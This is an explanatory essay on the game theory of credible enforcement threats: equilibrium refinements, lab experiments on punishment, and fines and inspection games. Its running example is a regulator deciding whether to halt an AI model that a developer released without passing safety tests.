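# When enforcing a rule costs the enforcer: the credibility of threats in regulation and company safety rules

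## Why might an enforcer not carry out its own threat?

Regulators, company boards and safety committees get people to follow rules by threatening penalties. While everyone obeys, the threat places almost no burden on the enforcer. Once someone breaks the rule, imposing the penalty may do the enforcer more harm than good, and an enforcer that considers only future consequences will then prefer not to impose it. If the people subject to the rule expect this, the rule deters nobody. Game theorists call a threat credible if whoever made it would want to carry it out when the time came. Economists studied this problem in wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence in the 1950s, and by the 1970s they had extended the analysis to inflation, patents and flood control.

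Suppose an AI developer must pass a set of safety tests before releasing a model, and an enforcer, either a government agency or a safety committee inside the company, has said it will halt any model released without passing them. The developer skips the tests and releases the model anyway. Within a week, thousands of customers are using it in their products. Much of the damage the tests should have prevented has already happened, and a halt would cause outages, complaints and weeks of extra work. The enforcer now has to decide whether it still wants to impose the halt it announced.

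### The release example

If we assign payoffs to the outcomes, we can solve this as a game between the firm and the enforcer. The firm moves first and either complies with the rule or violates it. If it complies, the game ends and both players get 0, the baseline for the other payoffs. If it violates the rule, the enforcer sees the violation and either lets it pass or enforces the rule.

In this example, with arbitrary units, a firm gains 4 by breaking a rule, say from reaching the market early, and a penalty takes away 10. The enforcer loses 6 from the violation because it has to answer for the harm. If it enforces the rule, it loses another 3 and averts 1 of the 6, because by then most of the harm has happened or will happen regardless.

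The game tree has two decision points and three endings. The firm chooses first. If it complies, the game ends with payoffs of (0, 0), with the firm's listed first. If it violates the rule, the enforcer chooses whether to enforce. Letting the violation pass gives payoffs of (4, -6). Enforcing gives (-6, -8), because the firm gets 4 - 10 and the enforcer gets -6 - 3 + 1. Enforcing therefore leaves the enforcer worse off by 2, which is the net cost of enforcing, the 3 it spends minus the 1 it averts.

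These numbers are payoffs, and a payoff covers everything a player cares about in an outcome, embarrassment and conscience included. A strategy is a complete plan for the game, with an instruction for every fork where the player might have to choose, even a fork that play never reaches. The enforcer therefore has a strategy (enforce after a violation, or let it pass) even when the firm complies and the enforcer never has to act. Combining the firm's two strategies with the enforcer's two gives four cases:

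| | Enforcer plans to enforce | Enforcer plans to let pass |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Firm violates | -6, -8 | 4, -6 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

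In two of the four cases, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In the first, the firm violates and the enforcer plans to let it pass. The firm gets 4, where complying would give it 0, and the enforcer gets -6, where enforcing would give it -8. In the second, the firm complies and the enforcer plans to enforce. The firm gets 0, where violating would give it -6, and the enforcer gets 0 under either plan because it never has to act on it. In each of the other two cases, the firm would gain by switching. A firm that complies under a lenient enforcer could gain 4 by violating, and a firm that violates under a strict one could gain 6 by complying.

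So the same game, with the same payoffs, has one equilibrium in which the firm obeys a threat that it never tests and another in which it violates and the enforcer looks away. (These are the equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that nobody randomises. The firm does not need certainty in order to comply. If it expects enforcement with probability p, violating is worth 4 - 10p, which is zero or less once p reaches 0.4.)

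The compliance equilibrium looks suspect because it depends on a plan that the enforcer would abandon as soon as it had to act. It still meets the Nash condition, which only compares each player's payoffs given what the other actually does. When the firm complies, the enforcer never has to carry out the plan. Stricter tests, beginning with subgame perfection, also examine the choice the enforcer would face if the firm did not comply.

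### The cost before the violation and the cost after it

The enforcer makes the threat before the firm has moved, and if the threat works, the enforcer loses nothing because no halt takes place. As Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining*, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Open tolerance would leave the enforcer at -6, so a threat that works is worth 6 by comparison.

After the release, the enforcer cannot recover 5 of the 6 units at stake. It can spend 3 to save the remaining 1, or spend nothing, so it does better by not carrying out the threat. This can be true even if it cares about safety as much as before and was right to announce the threat. The threat was worth making because it might have deterred the release, which has now happened.

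An enforcer's best plan today may no longer be its best choice when the time comes to act, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses stand, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people believed the government would never build levees, they would leave the plain empty. But they know that if enough of them build, the government will protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The penalty in this example is refusing protection, which hurts the government as well as the householders.

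Kydland and Prescott's use of the word "consistent" can mislead. They call a policy consistent if it is the best available in every period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later policymakers will choose in the same way. In their flood plain example, a consistent policy leads people to build houses on the plain. The optimal plan, which keeps the plain empty, is inconsistent.

In Kydland and Prescott's account, policymakers may not carry out a threat even if they share an objective, know what their actions will do and take the whole future into account. This is because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how people's expectations of his choice affect what they do today. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the point to disaster relief. Helping flood victims is desirable after a flood, and the public has seen governments do it before, so an announcement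 that there will be no bailout this time sounds unconvincing.

Kydland and Prescott observe that the houses go up "in the absence of a law prohibiting" them. A ban may prevent this if officials can stop the builders before they start. If the houses are already standing, though, someone must enforce the ban by pulling them down, and an official may prefer to skip that costly penalty too. Putting a rule into law does not by itself change the enforcer's choice between -6 and -8.

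### Threats, promises and commitments

The enforcer in the release example wants the firm to believe that it will do something it would rather not do. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), defines a threat in a similar way, as announcing an act that one would clearly prefer not to perform if the time came. He suggests the word "warning" for announcing an act that one would want to perform anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, whereas telling him that you will shoot is a threat. The announcement "we will halt your model" is a threat as long as halting the model would leave the enforcer worse off than not halting it.

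Whether the firm should believe the threat depends on the enforcer's own alternatives. The firm's potential loss determines only whether it would give way to a threat it believed. Some game theorists of the 1950s judged a threat's plausibility partly by how much more it would hurt the target than the enforcer, here 10 against a net 2, but Schelling argued that they were wrong.

An enforcer can make its threat more credible through a commitment, a step taken beforehand that removes the option of not enforcing or makes that option worse for the enforcer. An ordinary commitment fixes what a player will do, but a threat, in Schelling's account, is a commitment to a reaction, which depends on what the firm does first. A promise is also conditional, but it works in the other side's favour. Schelling leans towards defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can either enforce or release.

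Threats often need to be paired with promises. A firm has no reason to run tests if it expects the enforcer to halt its model either way, so the threat to halt untested models works only with a promise to leave tested ones alone. Schelling's example is the hunt for spies and conspirators, who will not come forward under relentless pursuit unless the pursuer also offers immunity to those who do. According to *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats between states, a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds.

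Time inconsistency also affects promises. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. The government wants inventors to count on exclusive rights before they invent something, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. In the release example, an enforcer that had promised quick approval in return for honest test results might be tempted to break its promise after reading them.

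Schelling's best-known point is that having fewer options can make a player stronger. He wrote in the 1956 essay that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the bet. The most he can sensibly pay is now $16,000. He gets the house for less because he has made himself worse off in every outcome where he pays more.

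The release example works the same way. If the enforcer cannot let a violation pass, the firm gets 0 for complying and -6 for violating, so it complies. The enforcer then gets 0, whereas with both options open it could have ended up with -6. Penalizing the enforcer for letting a violation pass can have the same effect without removing the option. Letting it pass gives the enforcer -6 and enforcing gives it -8, so any penalty above 2 makes enforcing the better choice. A penalty of 3, for example, lowers the payoff from letting it pass to -9.

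Committing in advance to punish violations is risky for the enforcer. If the firm doesn't know about the commitment before it acts, the commitment can't deter it, and the enforcer has given up its freedom for nothing. If the firm knows but violates the rule anyway, by mistake or because it doesn't believe the threat, the enforcer must punish it and receive a payoff of -8, when without the commitment it could have held back and received -6.

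### What enforcing costs

The 3 in the release example combines several kinds of loss, and a halt that the US government ordered in June 2026 showed most of them. On 9 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The order was an export control, and by Anthropic's account governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding, so the case is better evidence about the losses a halt causes than about whether enforcers carry out their threats.

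An enforcer may not carry out its threat because doing so takes money and staff time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company. A Commerce Department centre also tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Enforcement can also reduce output or interrupt service. Fable 5's customers went without it for nearly three weeks. If a safety committee inside a company imposed a similar interruption, its own employer would lose revenue.

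An enforcer may also hold back because carrying out the threat would harm bystanders. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter against the halt. According to AP's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), their main complaint was that it took good tools away from people who defend computer systems. They also feared losing ground to rivals, since in their view Chinese models were only months behind. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* noted that the controls ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. The timing does not show that the halt helped anyone catch up, but such news makes a halt harder to defend. The letter was also political backlash. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI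 Models*, the signatories accused the government of unsettling the market and risking America's lead without a real danger to justify it.

These are critics' claims, not measurements, and two of them are hard to reconcile. The signatories held that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, defenders could use other models and lost less than the signatories suggested in their letter. But attackers could use other models too, in which case the halt averted little harm. Anthropic, which had a strong interest in this result, reported that all the models it tested could reproduce the one exploit in question. Such substitutes are one reason the harm averted in the release example is only 1.

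Other people's losses count in the enforcer's payoff only to the extent that the enforcer feels them, through its legal mandate, its budget, its conscience or the complaints it receives. The same halt can therefore be a threat from one enforcer and a warning from another. A committee whose members own shares in the company may well feel the full loss of 3. An agency that cared about safety and heard little from customers might feel a loss of 0.5, and it would gladly accept that to avert a loss of 1.

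## Which tests tell an empty threat from a real one?

A threat that the firm obeys can meet the Nash condition even if the enforcer would not carry it out. Since the 1960s, game theorists have proposed stricter conditions, called refinements of Nash equilibrium, that also apply to what players would do in situations that never arise in equilibrium.

According to *Credible Threats* (2025), this literature treats threats as choices and rules out acts that a player would not want to perform. Announcing a threat matters in this analysis only if it changes somebody's payoffs.

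### Solving the release example backwards

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the oldest of these tests in 1965. It uses subgames, which are parts of a game that people could play as separate games. A subgame starts at a single decision point, where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far, and it contains everything that can follow. If a player later cannot tell two situations apart, the subgame contains both or neither. The whole game is also a subgame. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

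The release example has two subgames: the whole game, and the smaller game after a violation, in which the enforcer makes a single choice. In a finite game where each player sees all earlier moves, we can find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. After a violation, the enforcer gets -6 if it lets the violation pass and -8 if it enforces the rule with a halt, so it lets the violation pass. We can then replace the enforcer's decision with the resulting payoffs, (4, -6), where the firm's payoff is listed first. The firm now chooses between 0 for complying and 4 for violating, so it violates.

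In the only equilibrium that passes, the firm releases the untested model and the enforcer does not enforce the rule. The compliance equilibrium fails because, at the enforcer's decision, enforcing yields -8 and not enforcing yields -6.

The same comparison shows whether any one-off threat is credible. Let h be the harm that a violation does to the enforcer, c the cost of enforcing, and a the part of the harm that enforcing averts. The enforcer's payoff is -h if it ignores the violation and -h - c + a if it enforces. Enforcing is at least as good only if a ≥ c. A one-off threat is therefore credible only if enforcing averts at least as much harm as it costs, with both measured after the violation.

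The total harm does not affect this comparison. If the violation harmed the enforcer by 600 instead of 6 and a halt still averted only 1, the threat would be just as empty. The firm's loss of 10 does not affect it either, so a harsher penalty does not make enforcement more likely, which is consistent with Schelling's argument. If a and c are equal, the enforcer is indifferent and both of the original equilibria pass the test. The condition applies only to single encounters. An enforcer that will face many firms in sequence seems to have a further reason to punish the early ones, and Selten's chain-store paradox concerns whether that reason is sound.

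The test also leaves out money that the enforcer has already spent. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005), a textbook chapter, illustrates this with nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of an out-of-court settlement. A plaintiff's threat to go to trial is empty if he would spend more on the trial than he could expect to win, but if he pays the costs early, going to trial may cost him little more. In the release example, an enforcer that had spent 2.5 of its 3 on preparations before the violation would have to pay only 0.5 more to avert 1, so its threat would pass the test. It would lose the 2.5 even if the firm complied, but that is still better than the -6 of open tolerance.

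### When the enforcer sees the release but not the flaw

Solving the game backwards required the enforcer to know exactly what the firm had done. Suppose instead that the firm can stay out of the market, release a model with a minor flaw, or release one with a major flaw. The enforcer can see that the firm has released a model but cannot tell whether the flaw is minor or major. Staying out gives both players 0, and a release with a major flaw has the same payoffs as in the release example. With a minor flaw, the harm to the enforcer falls from 6 to 2, and the firm's gain rises from 4 to 5 because it has fewer angry customers. A halt still takes 3 from the enforcer and 10 from the firm, and prevents 1 unit of harm.

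| | Enforcer plans to halt | Enforcer plans to let pass |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Firm releases with a minor flaw | -5, -4 | 5, -2 |
| Firm releases with a major flaw | -6, -8 | 4, -6 |

Halting leaves the enforcer 2 worse off whichever flaw the model has, so the threat is as empty as before, but it now passes the test of subgame perfection. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm stays out and the enforcer plans to halt any release. Subgame perfection could rule this equilibrium out only if a subgame started at the enforcer's choice, and none does. The enforcer could be at either of two points in the tree, one after each kind of release, and does not know which. (Game theorists call such a group of points an information set.) A subgame has to start at a single point that the player can identify, so the only subgame here is the whole game, and every Nash equilibrium of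 the game is therefore subgame perfect.

The enforcer would let the release pass whatever the missing information showed, but the lack of that information is still enough to hide that the threat is empty. Few real enforcers are better informed. A regulator or a safety committee often learns that a product is out before it learns what is wrong with it.

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten conceded that his earlier definition of a "perfect" equilibrium had not removed every difficulty with the parts of a game that play never reaches, and that he had used the word "perfect" too soon. He renamed the old notion "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter test, which allows for small mistakes by the players.

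### Beliefs that could justify a halt

An enforcer that cannot see the flaw has to act on a guess, and a perfect Bayesian equilibrium includes that guess. For every decision, it specifies what the player would do and how likely the player considers each situation it might be in. The player's choice must be the best one given those beliefs. The beliefs must follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, wherever that rule applies.

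Let m be the probability the enforcer assigns to a major flaw when it sees a release. Halting the release gives the enforcer -8m - 4(1 - m) = -4 - 4m. Letting it pass gives -6m - 2(1 - m) = -2 - 4m. Letting it pass is better by 2 for every value of m, so the threat to halt is empty whatever the enforcer believes about the flaw. The firm expects no halt, so it releases the model with the minor flaw and gets 5.

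We have to write the beliefs down because we cannot always calculate them. If the firm's strategy is to stay out, a release has probability zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. As the game theorist Milchtaich explains, the beliefs then concern an event that should not have happened if the players had kept to their strategies. The simplest form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief at such a point. Milchtaich calls the notion "somewhat nebulous", and writers on the subject differ over what further limits to add.

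Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed a more exact version in *Sequential Equilibria*. They require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given beliefs at every information set, including those that are never reached. They also restrict the beliefs at unreached sets. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, explain that we derive these beliefs from strategies that give every move a positive probability, and then take the limit.

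To apply Kreps and Wilson's rule, we imagine that firms sometimes slip. Suppose a firm that means to stay out accidentally releases a model with a minor flaw in 3 cases out of 3,000, and one with a major flaw in 1 case out of 3,000. Releases now have a positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives m = 1/4. If both accidents become rarer in the same proportion, m stays at 1/4, so the rule permits this belief. Other ratios of minor to major accidents could give any value from 0 to 1, so in this game the rule leaves the enforcer as free to choose its beliefs as perfect Bayesian equilibrium does. It can be stricter in games with more players or more stages, where one pattern of slips has to account for several beliefs at once.

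### A halt that depends on the odds

The enforcer's beliefs start to matter when a halt would be right for a release with a major flaw but wrong for one with a minor flaw. Suppose a major flaw does harm of 12 instead of 6, and all of that harm still lies ahead when the enforcer decides. A halt then averts 12 if the flaw is major and nothing if it is minor, and it costs 3 either way. If the enforcer puts the chance of a major flaw at m, it expects a halt to avert 12m. It will halt only if 12m is at least 3, so m must be at least 1/4.

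With the firm's payoffs as before, two outcomes pass. In one, the firm releases a model with a minor flaw, and the enforcer, correctly believing the flaw is minor, does nothing. In the other, the firm releases nothing because the enforcer would halt any release. The enforcer would do so because it would believe, for example, that a released model had a 50% chance of a major flaw, so a halt would avert a loss of 6 on average at a cost of 3.

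The suspicion behind that threat makes little sense given the firm's own interests. The firm's payoff is 1 higher with a minor flaw than with a major one whatever the enforcer does, so a firm that released anything would presumably release the model with the minor flaw. But a threat based on such a suspicion can still pass the tests of both perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium, because neither limits how likely one slip is relative to another.

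An enforcer has a better basis for its beliefs if the danger is a matter of chance. Suppose a developer that skips the tests does not know whether its model is dangerous, but both it and the enforcer know that 1 in 10 untested models is. Let the firm's gain be 4 and its penalty 10, as in the release example. A halt would avert an average harm of 1.2 and cost the enforcer 3, so the enforcer lets an untested model pass. Now suppose a warning sign, such as a burst of abuse reports, follows 80% of dangerous releases and 20% of safe ones. Out of 100 releases, 8 dangerous ones and 18 safe ones show the sign. When the enforcer sees it, the probability of danger rises to 8/26, or about 0.31. A halt then averts an average harm of about 3.7, which exceeds its cost of 3, so the enforcer carries it out.

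The threat is now credible, but only for the 26 releases in 100 that show the sign. A firm that expects a halt with probability 0.26 still gains 4 - 2.6 = 1.4 on average, so it releases the model anyway. The enforcer would have to halt at least 40% of releases to deter it.

### Mistakes and dominated plans

In 1975 Selten proposed a stricter test, which examines the enforcer's choice in a different way. It applies to games in which players can make mistakes, as if their hands trembled, so that at each decision a player makes every possible move with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the probability of mistakes approaches zero.

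In the release example, suppose a firm that means to comply releases the model by mistake in 1 case out of 100. The enforcer then loses 0.08 on average if it plans to enforce and 0.06 if it plans to let violations pass. The gap narrows as mistakes become rarer, but planning to enforce remains worse as long as any chance of a mistake remains. The compliance equilibrium therefore fails the trembling-hand test, and so does the empty threat in the game where halting loses 2 whichever flaw the model has. According to Selten's *Reexamination*, every finite game in which players remember their own past moves and information has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and every such equilibrium is also subgame perfect, though not every subgame perfect equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

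Weak dominance gives the same result for both games without referring to mistakes or beliefs. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and does better in at least one case. In the release example, the enforcer's two plans do equally well against a firm that complies, but letting the violation pass does better by 2 against a firm that violates. The plan to enforce is therefore weakly dominated. When the enforcer cannot see the flaw, letting releases pass gives 0, -2 and -6 against the firm's three strategies, while halting gives 0, -4 and -8, so the plan to halt is also weakly dominated.

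The suspicious halt is harder to remove. When a halt averts 12, halting does better than letting pass against a firm that releases a major flaw, so neither plan dominates the other. Trembling-hand perfection does not remove it either, because the firm may release a major flaw by mistake as often as a minor one. Applying dominance twice does remove it. The firm always does better with a minor flaw than with a major one, so we strike out the major flaw, and after that halting never does better than letting pass. Proper equilibrium, which the economist Roger Myerson proposed in 1978, has a similar effect. It requires players to make more harmful mistakes, measured by their own payoffs, far less often than less harmful ones, which drives m towards 0.

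| Test | What it assumes | What it excludes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfection | Players choose well in every part of the game that stands alone | The halt in the release example | Empty threats where the enforcer cannot tell which violation occurred |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Players choose well given their beliefs, and follow Bayes' rule where it applies | Halts that no belief could justify | Halts that rest on far-fetched suspicion |
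| Sequential equilibrium | The same, with beliefs that some pattern of rare slips could produce | Beliefs that fit no such pattern | Far-fetched suspicion, if slips can occur in any proportion |
| Trembling-hand perfection | Plans stay best when players make rare mistakes | Plans that lose as soon as a mistake is possible | The same suspicion, for the same reason |
| Weak dominance | Nobody keeps a plan that can only do as well or worse | Halts that lose after every kind of violation | Halts that would pay only against an act the firm has no reason to choose |

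The more demanding tests agree more often than their definitions suggest. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen use an earlier result to show that trembling-hand perfect and sequential equilibria coincide in generic games, roughly all games except those with special payoff patterns such as exact ties. In the exceptions, the result can depend on how a test is applied. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that trembling-hand perfection always rules out weakly dominated strategies when applied to a table of complete strategies, but may not when applied move by move in the game tree. For someone judging an enforcer's threat, these differences matter less than whether the enforcer can see what the firm did and what the enforcer would have to believe in order to act.

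### Do people rely on each other's self-interest?

In all of these tests, the firm predicts the enforcer's choice by working out what would be best for the enforcer. In *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others*, Beard and Beil (1994) tested whether people will stake money on that kind of prediction. Player A could end the game at once, taking $9.75 and leaving $3 for player B, or let B choose between two outcomes. The first paid $10 to A and $5 to B, and the second paid $3 to A and $4.75 to B. B earns 25 cents more from the first outcome, so by backward induction A should let B choose, which would earn A 25 cents more than ending the game.

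The game has the same form as the release example. Relying on B is like breaking a rule because you expect the enforcer to act in its own interest, and B can respond by giving up 25 cents to take $7 away from A. In *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011), 66% of the 35 A players took the safe $9.75. Of the 12 B players who got to choose, 2 picked the outcome that was worse for both players.

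Playing safe was the better choice for A, because relying on B pays more only if B makes the better choice over 96% of the time. Only 10 of the 12 B players did, so relying on B earned about $8.83 on average, compared with $9.75 for playing safe. In another version, the experimenters cut A's safe payoff to $7, and only 20% of 25 A players took it. When they instead kept the safe payoff at $9.75 and raised B's cost of making the harmful choice to $2, 47% of 32 A players still played safe. Every B player who got to choose in these two versions made the better choice, so the A players who played safe in the last one earned 25 cents less than those who relied on B.

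Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran a similar game with smaller sums. A could take 80 cents, or rely on B and get either 90 or 20. By Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's count, 16% of A players took the 80 cents when the harmful choice cost B 60 cents, and every B player who got to choose avoided it. When the harmful choice cost B 2 cents, 52% of A players took the 80 cents, and a quarter of the B players who got to choose made the harmful choice. In theory, a threat is just as empty at a net cost of 2 cents as at 60, but these results suggest that a firm should worry more about a threat that costs the enforcer less to carry out.

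Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn also ran the $9.75 game, in euros, over ten rounds with a new partner each time. B players decided without knowing what A had done, and they made the better choice in 81% of decisions. Envy might explain the rest, since B earns half as much as A even in the better outcome. So they ran a version in which that outcome paid both players 10, and the share was 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 60 B players in the two versions, 23 made the better choice every time, and the harmful choices were spread widely among the others. B also has no grievance in this game, because A's reliance raises B's income whatever B then does, whereas an enforcer does have a grievance against a firm that has just broken its rule.

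### Do people punish at a loss?

The ultimatum game is the simplest experiment on grievances. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, so her threat to refuse a low offer would be empty. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite several studies of this and related games in which many people were willing to punish behaviour they considered unfair.

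Fehr and Gächter's experiment put people in groups of four. In each of ten periods, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each member ended the period with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed. In one condition, members then saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's income for that period, up to all of it. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

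Participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiment contributed much more when they could pay to give each other punishment points. If all players cared only about money and everyone knew this, nobody would pay for points, the points would deter nobody, and contributions would be zero. When the groups were reshuffled every period, so that participants were mostly among strangers, average contributions were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In the final period, when punishment could no longer influence later behaviour, they were 1.9 and 12.3. In groups that stayed together, the averages were 7.5 and 17.0, and 82.5% of participants contributed all 20 tokens in the last period with punishment. A member of such a group who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which took away about two thirds of his income for the period and cost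 the others at least 6.8 tokens between them.

Fehr and Gächter conclude that free riders faced a credible threat of punishment and attribute it to anger. A later experimental paper, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), links such punishment to the wider question of why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again.

It is unclear how far this carries over to regulators and safety committees. The participants were students, and Fehr and Gächter recruited none from economics. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports several studies suggesting that economists behave in more self-interested ways, so the choice of participants may have affected the results. The punishers also spent their own tokens to punish people who had taken advantage of them minutes before. An official who halts a model spends an agency's budget and has to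 defend the decision to superiors, and a committee has to agree before it can act. Anger may fade in the meantime, or professional duty may replace it, but the experiments measured neither.

### Payoffs are not the same as money

Game theorists usually reply to such findings that the tests apply to everything the players care about, while the experimenters counted only the money. On this view, a responder who turns down $1 out of $10 has shown that she prefers nothing to that division, so her threat to refuse was never empty. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* similarly argues that critics keep refuting a theory of rational play that "does not say what you probably think it says".

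Fehr and Gächter tested a "standard model" that assumes people care only about their own material payoff and are capable of backward induction. The contributions they observed show that these assumptions cannot both hold, but backward induction could still hold if people are not purely selfish. They cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt that keeps backward induction but lets players care about fairness. In that model, even a minority of fair-minded players can sustain full cooperation because their threat to punish is credible.

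The release example works the same way. Suppose the enforcer resents defiance and gets satisfaction worth 3 from punishing a violation. Enforcing then gives it -5 and letting the violation pass still gives it -6, so it would enforce, and backward induction now leads to compliance. Nobody is punished and the enforcer ends up with 0. The resentful enforcer does better than a calm one, which illustrates Rasmusen's point that certain nonmonetary payoffs can benefit the player who has them.

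However, if we infer an enforcer's payoffs from what it did, every halt was worth it by definition and the test can never fail. To predict anything, we need independent evidence about the payoffs, such as the enforcer's mandate, its budget, who complains to it, or what it did in similar cases. Firms are seldom sure of these things, and even small doubts about them can change which outcomes pass the test.

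Some behaviour is also hard to explain by adding feelings to the payoffs. Some B players could have earned 10 for themselves and 10 for their partner, but chose 9.75 for themselves and 5 for the partner. They had no unfairness to correct and nobody to punish, so confusion or carelessness seems a likelier explanation. A firm might then reasonably expect an enforcer to act against its own interests sometimes, but this would have to happen often to deter the firm in the release example. If the enforcer mistakenly halted the model as often as B players made the harmful choice in Beard and Beil's $9.75 game, 2 times in 12, breaking the rule would still be worth about 2.3 to the firm.

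## What do higher fines achieve if the regulator cannot commit to inspect?

In the release example, the enforcer always learned that the firm had released its model, even when it could not tell how serious the flaw was. Many violations are harder to see. A regulator has to send someone to find out whether a factory treats its waste or whether a developer ran the safety tests it reported, and this costs money even if nothing is wrong. A threat to punish hidden violations is therefore credible only to the extent that the regulator is willing to inspect.

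### Becker's condition

Gary Becker founded the modern theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offence as a gamble. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a survey of environmental enforcement, gives the version that economists apply to firms. A firm that cares only about its average profit complies if the cost of complying is no greater than the probability of detection times the penalty. In the release example, where the penalty is 10, that probability has to be at least 0.4. Raising the penalty to 20 would lower the minimum to 0.2.

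This suggests that a regulator could deter violations cheaply by raising the fine and inspecting less, because inspections use staff and equipment, while a large fine may cost little more to impose than a small one. The savings can matter. Heyes cites a study of oil spills in US waters which estimated that preventing the release of one more gallon cost $5.50, including $1.52 for extra Coast Guard patrols. One reason he gives not to raise fines without limit is that inspectors sometimes accuse firms that have done nothing wrong.

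Becker's condition describes how a firm responds to a given probability of being caught, but the regulator's choices determine that probability. *Credible Criminal Enforcement* (Baker and Miceli, 2005) says that economic models of crime implicitly assume the government can commit to the fines, sentences and apprehension rates it chooses. In regulation, this would mean that the regulator announces an inspection rate, everyone believes it, and inspectors visit as often as announced, even if they never find a violation.

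Recent work on AI regulation often makes the same assumption. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, and finds that minimum safety standards do not reduce investment in safety and can raise it. Tsoy explicitly assumes "perfect enforcement", meaning audits with large enough fines and a fixed administrative cost. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Becker's condition to India's data protection law. In their example, a company pays 100 million rupees a year to comply. If it violates the law, there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and leads to a penalty, in which case it loses 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in reputation. The expected loss is 525 million, so the company complies, and it would still comply if the chance were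 only 3%.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. They model an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding any given fault in one year and a 69% chance over three. But they fix the number of checks in advance, so the auditor never decides whether checking is worth the money.

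### Letting the regulator choose

Suppose now that the regulator does decide. The release example needs three changes. The regulator cannot see a violation unless it inspects, which costs 1. An inspection catches the violation early enough to recover 5 of the 6 units of harm, where a halt after the release saved only 1. And the penalty is a fine of 10 that costs the regulator nothing to impose and brings it no revenue. The firm still gains 4 by violating. The regulator has to choose without knowing what the firm has done, which gives this table, with the firm's payoff first:

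| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 0, -1 | 0, 0 |
| Firm violates | -6, -2 | 4, -6 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game. It has no stable outcome in which each side always does the same thing. If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies, and the regulator then wastes 1 on every visit. If the regulator stops inspecting, the firm violates, which makes inspecting worthwhile again because it cuts the regulator's loss from 6 to 2.

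The only Nash equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides randomise. A player will randomise only if both options are equally good for it, which determines the *other* player's probabilities. For the firm this means 4 - 10p = 0, where p is now the probability of an inspection, so p must be 0.4. If the firm violates with probability q, an inspection recovers 5q on average and costs 1, so the regulator is indifferent only when q is 0.2. With many firms, the equilibrium could arise without anyone deliberately randomising, if one firm in five violates and the regulator visits two in five without knowing which are the violators.

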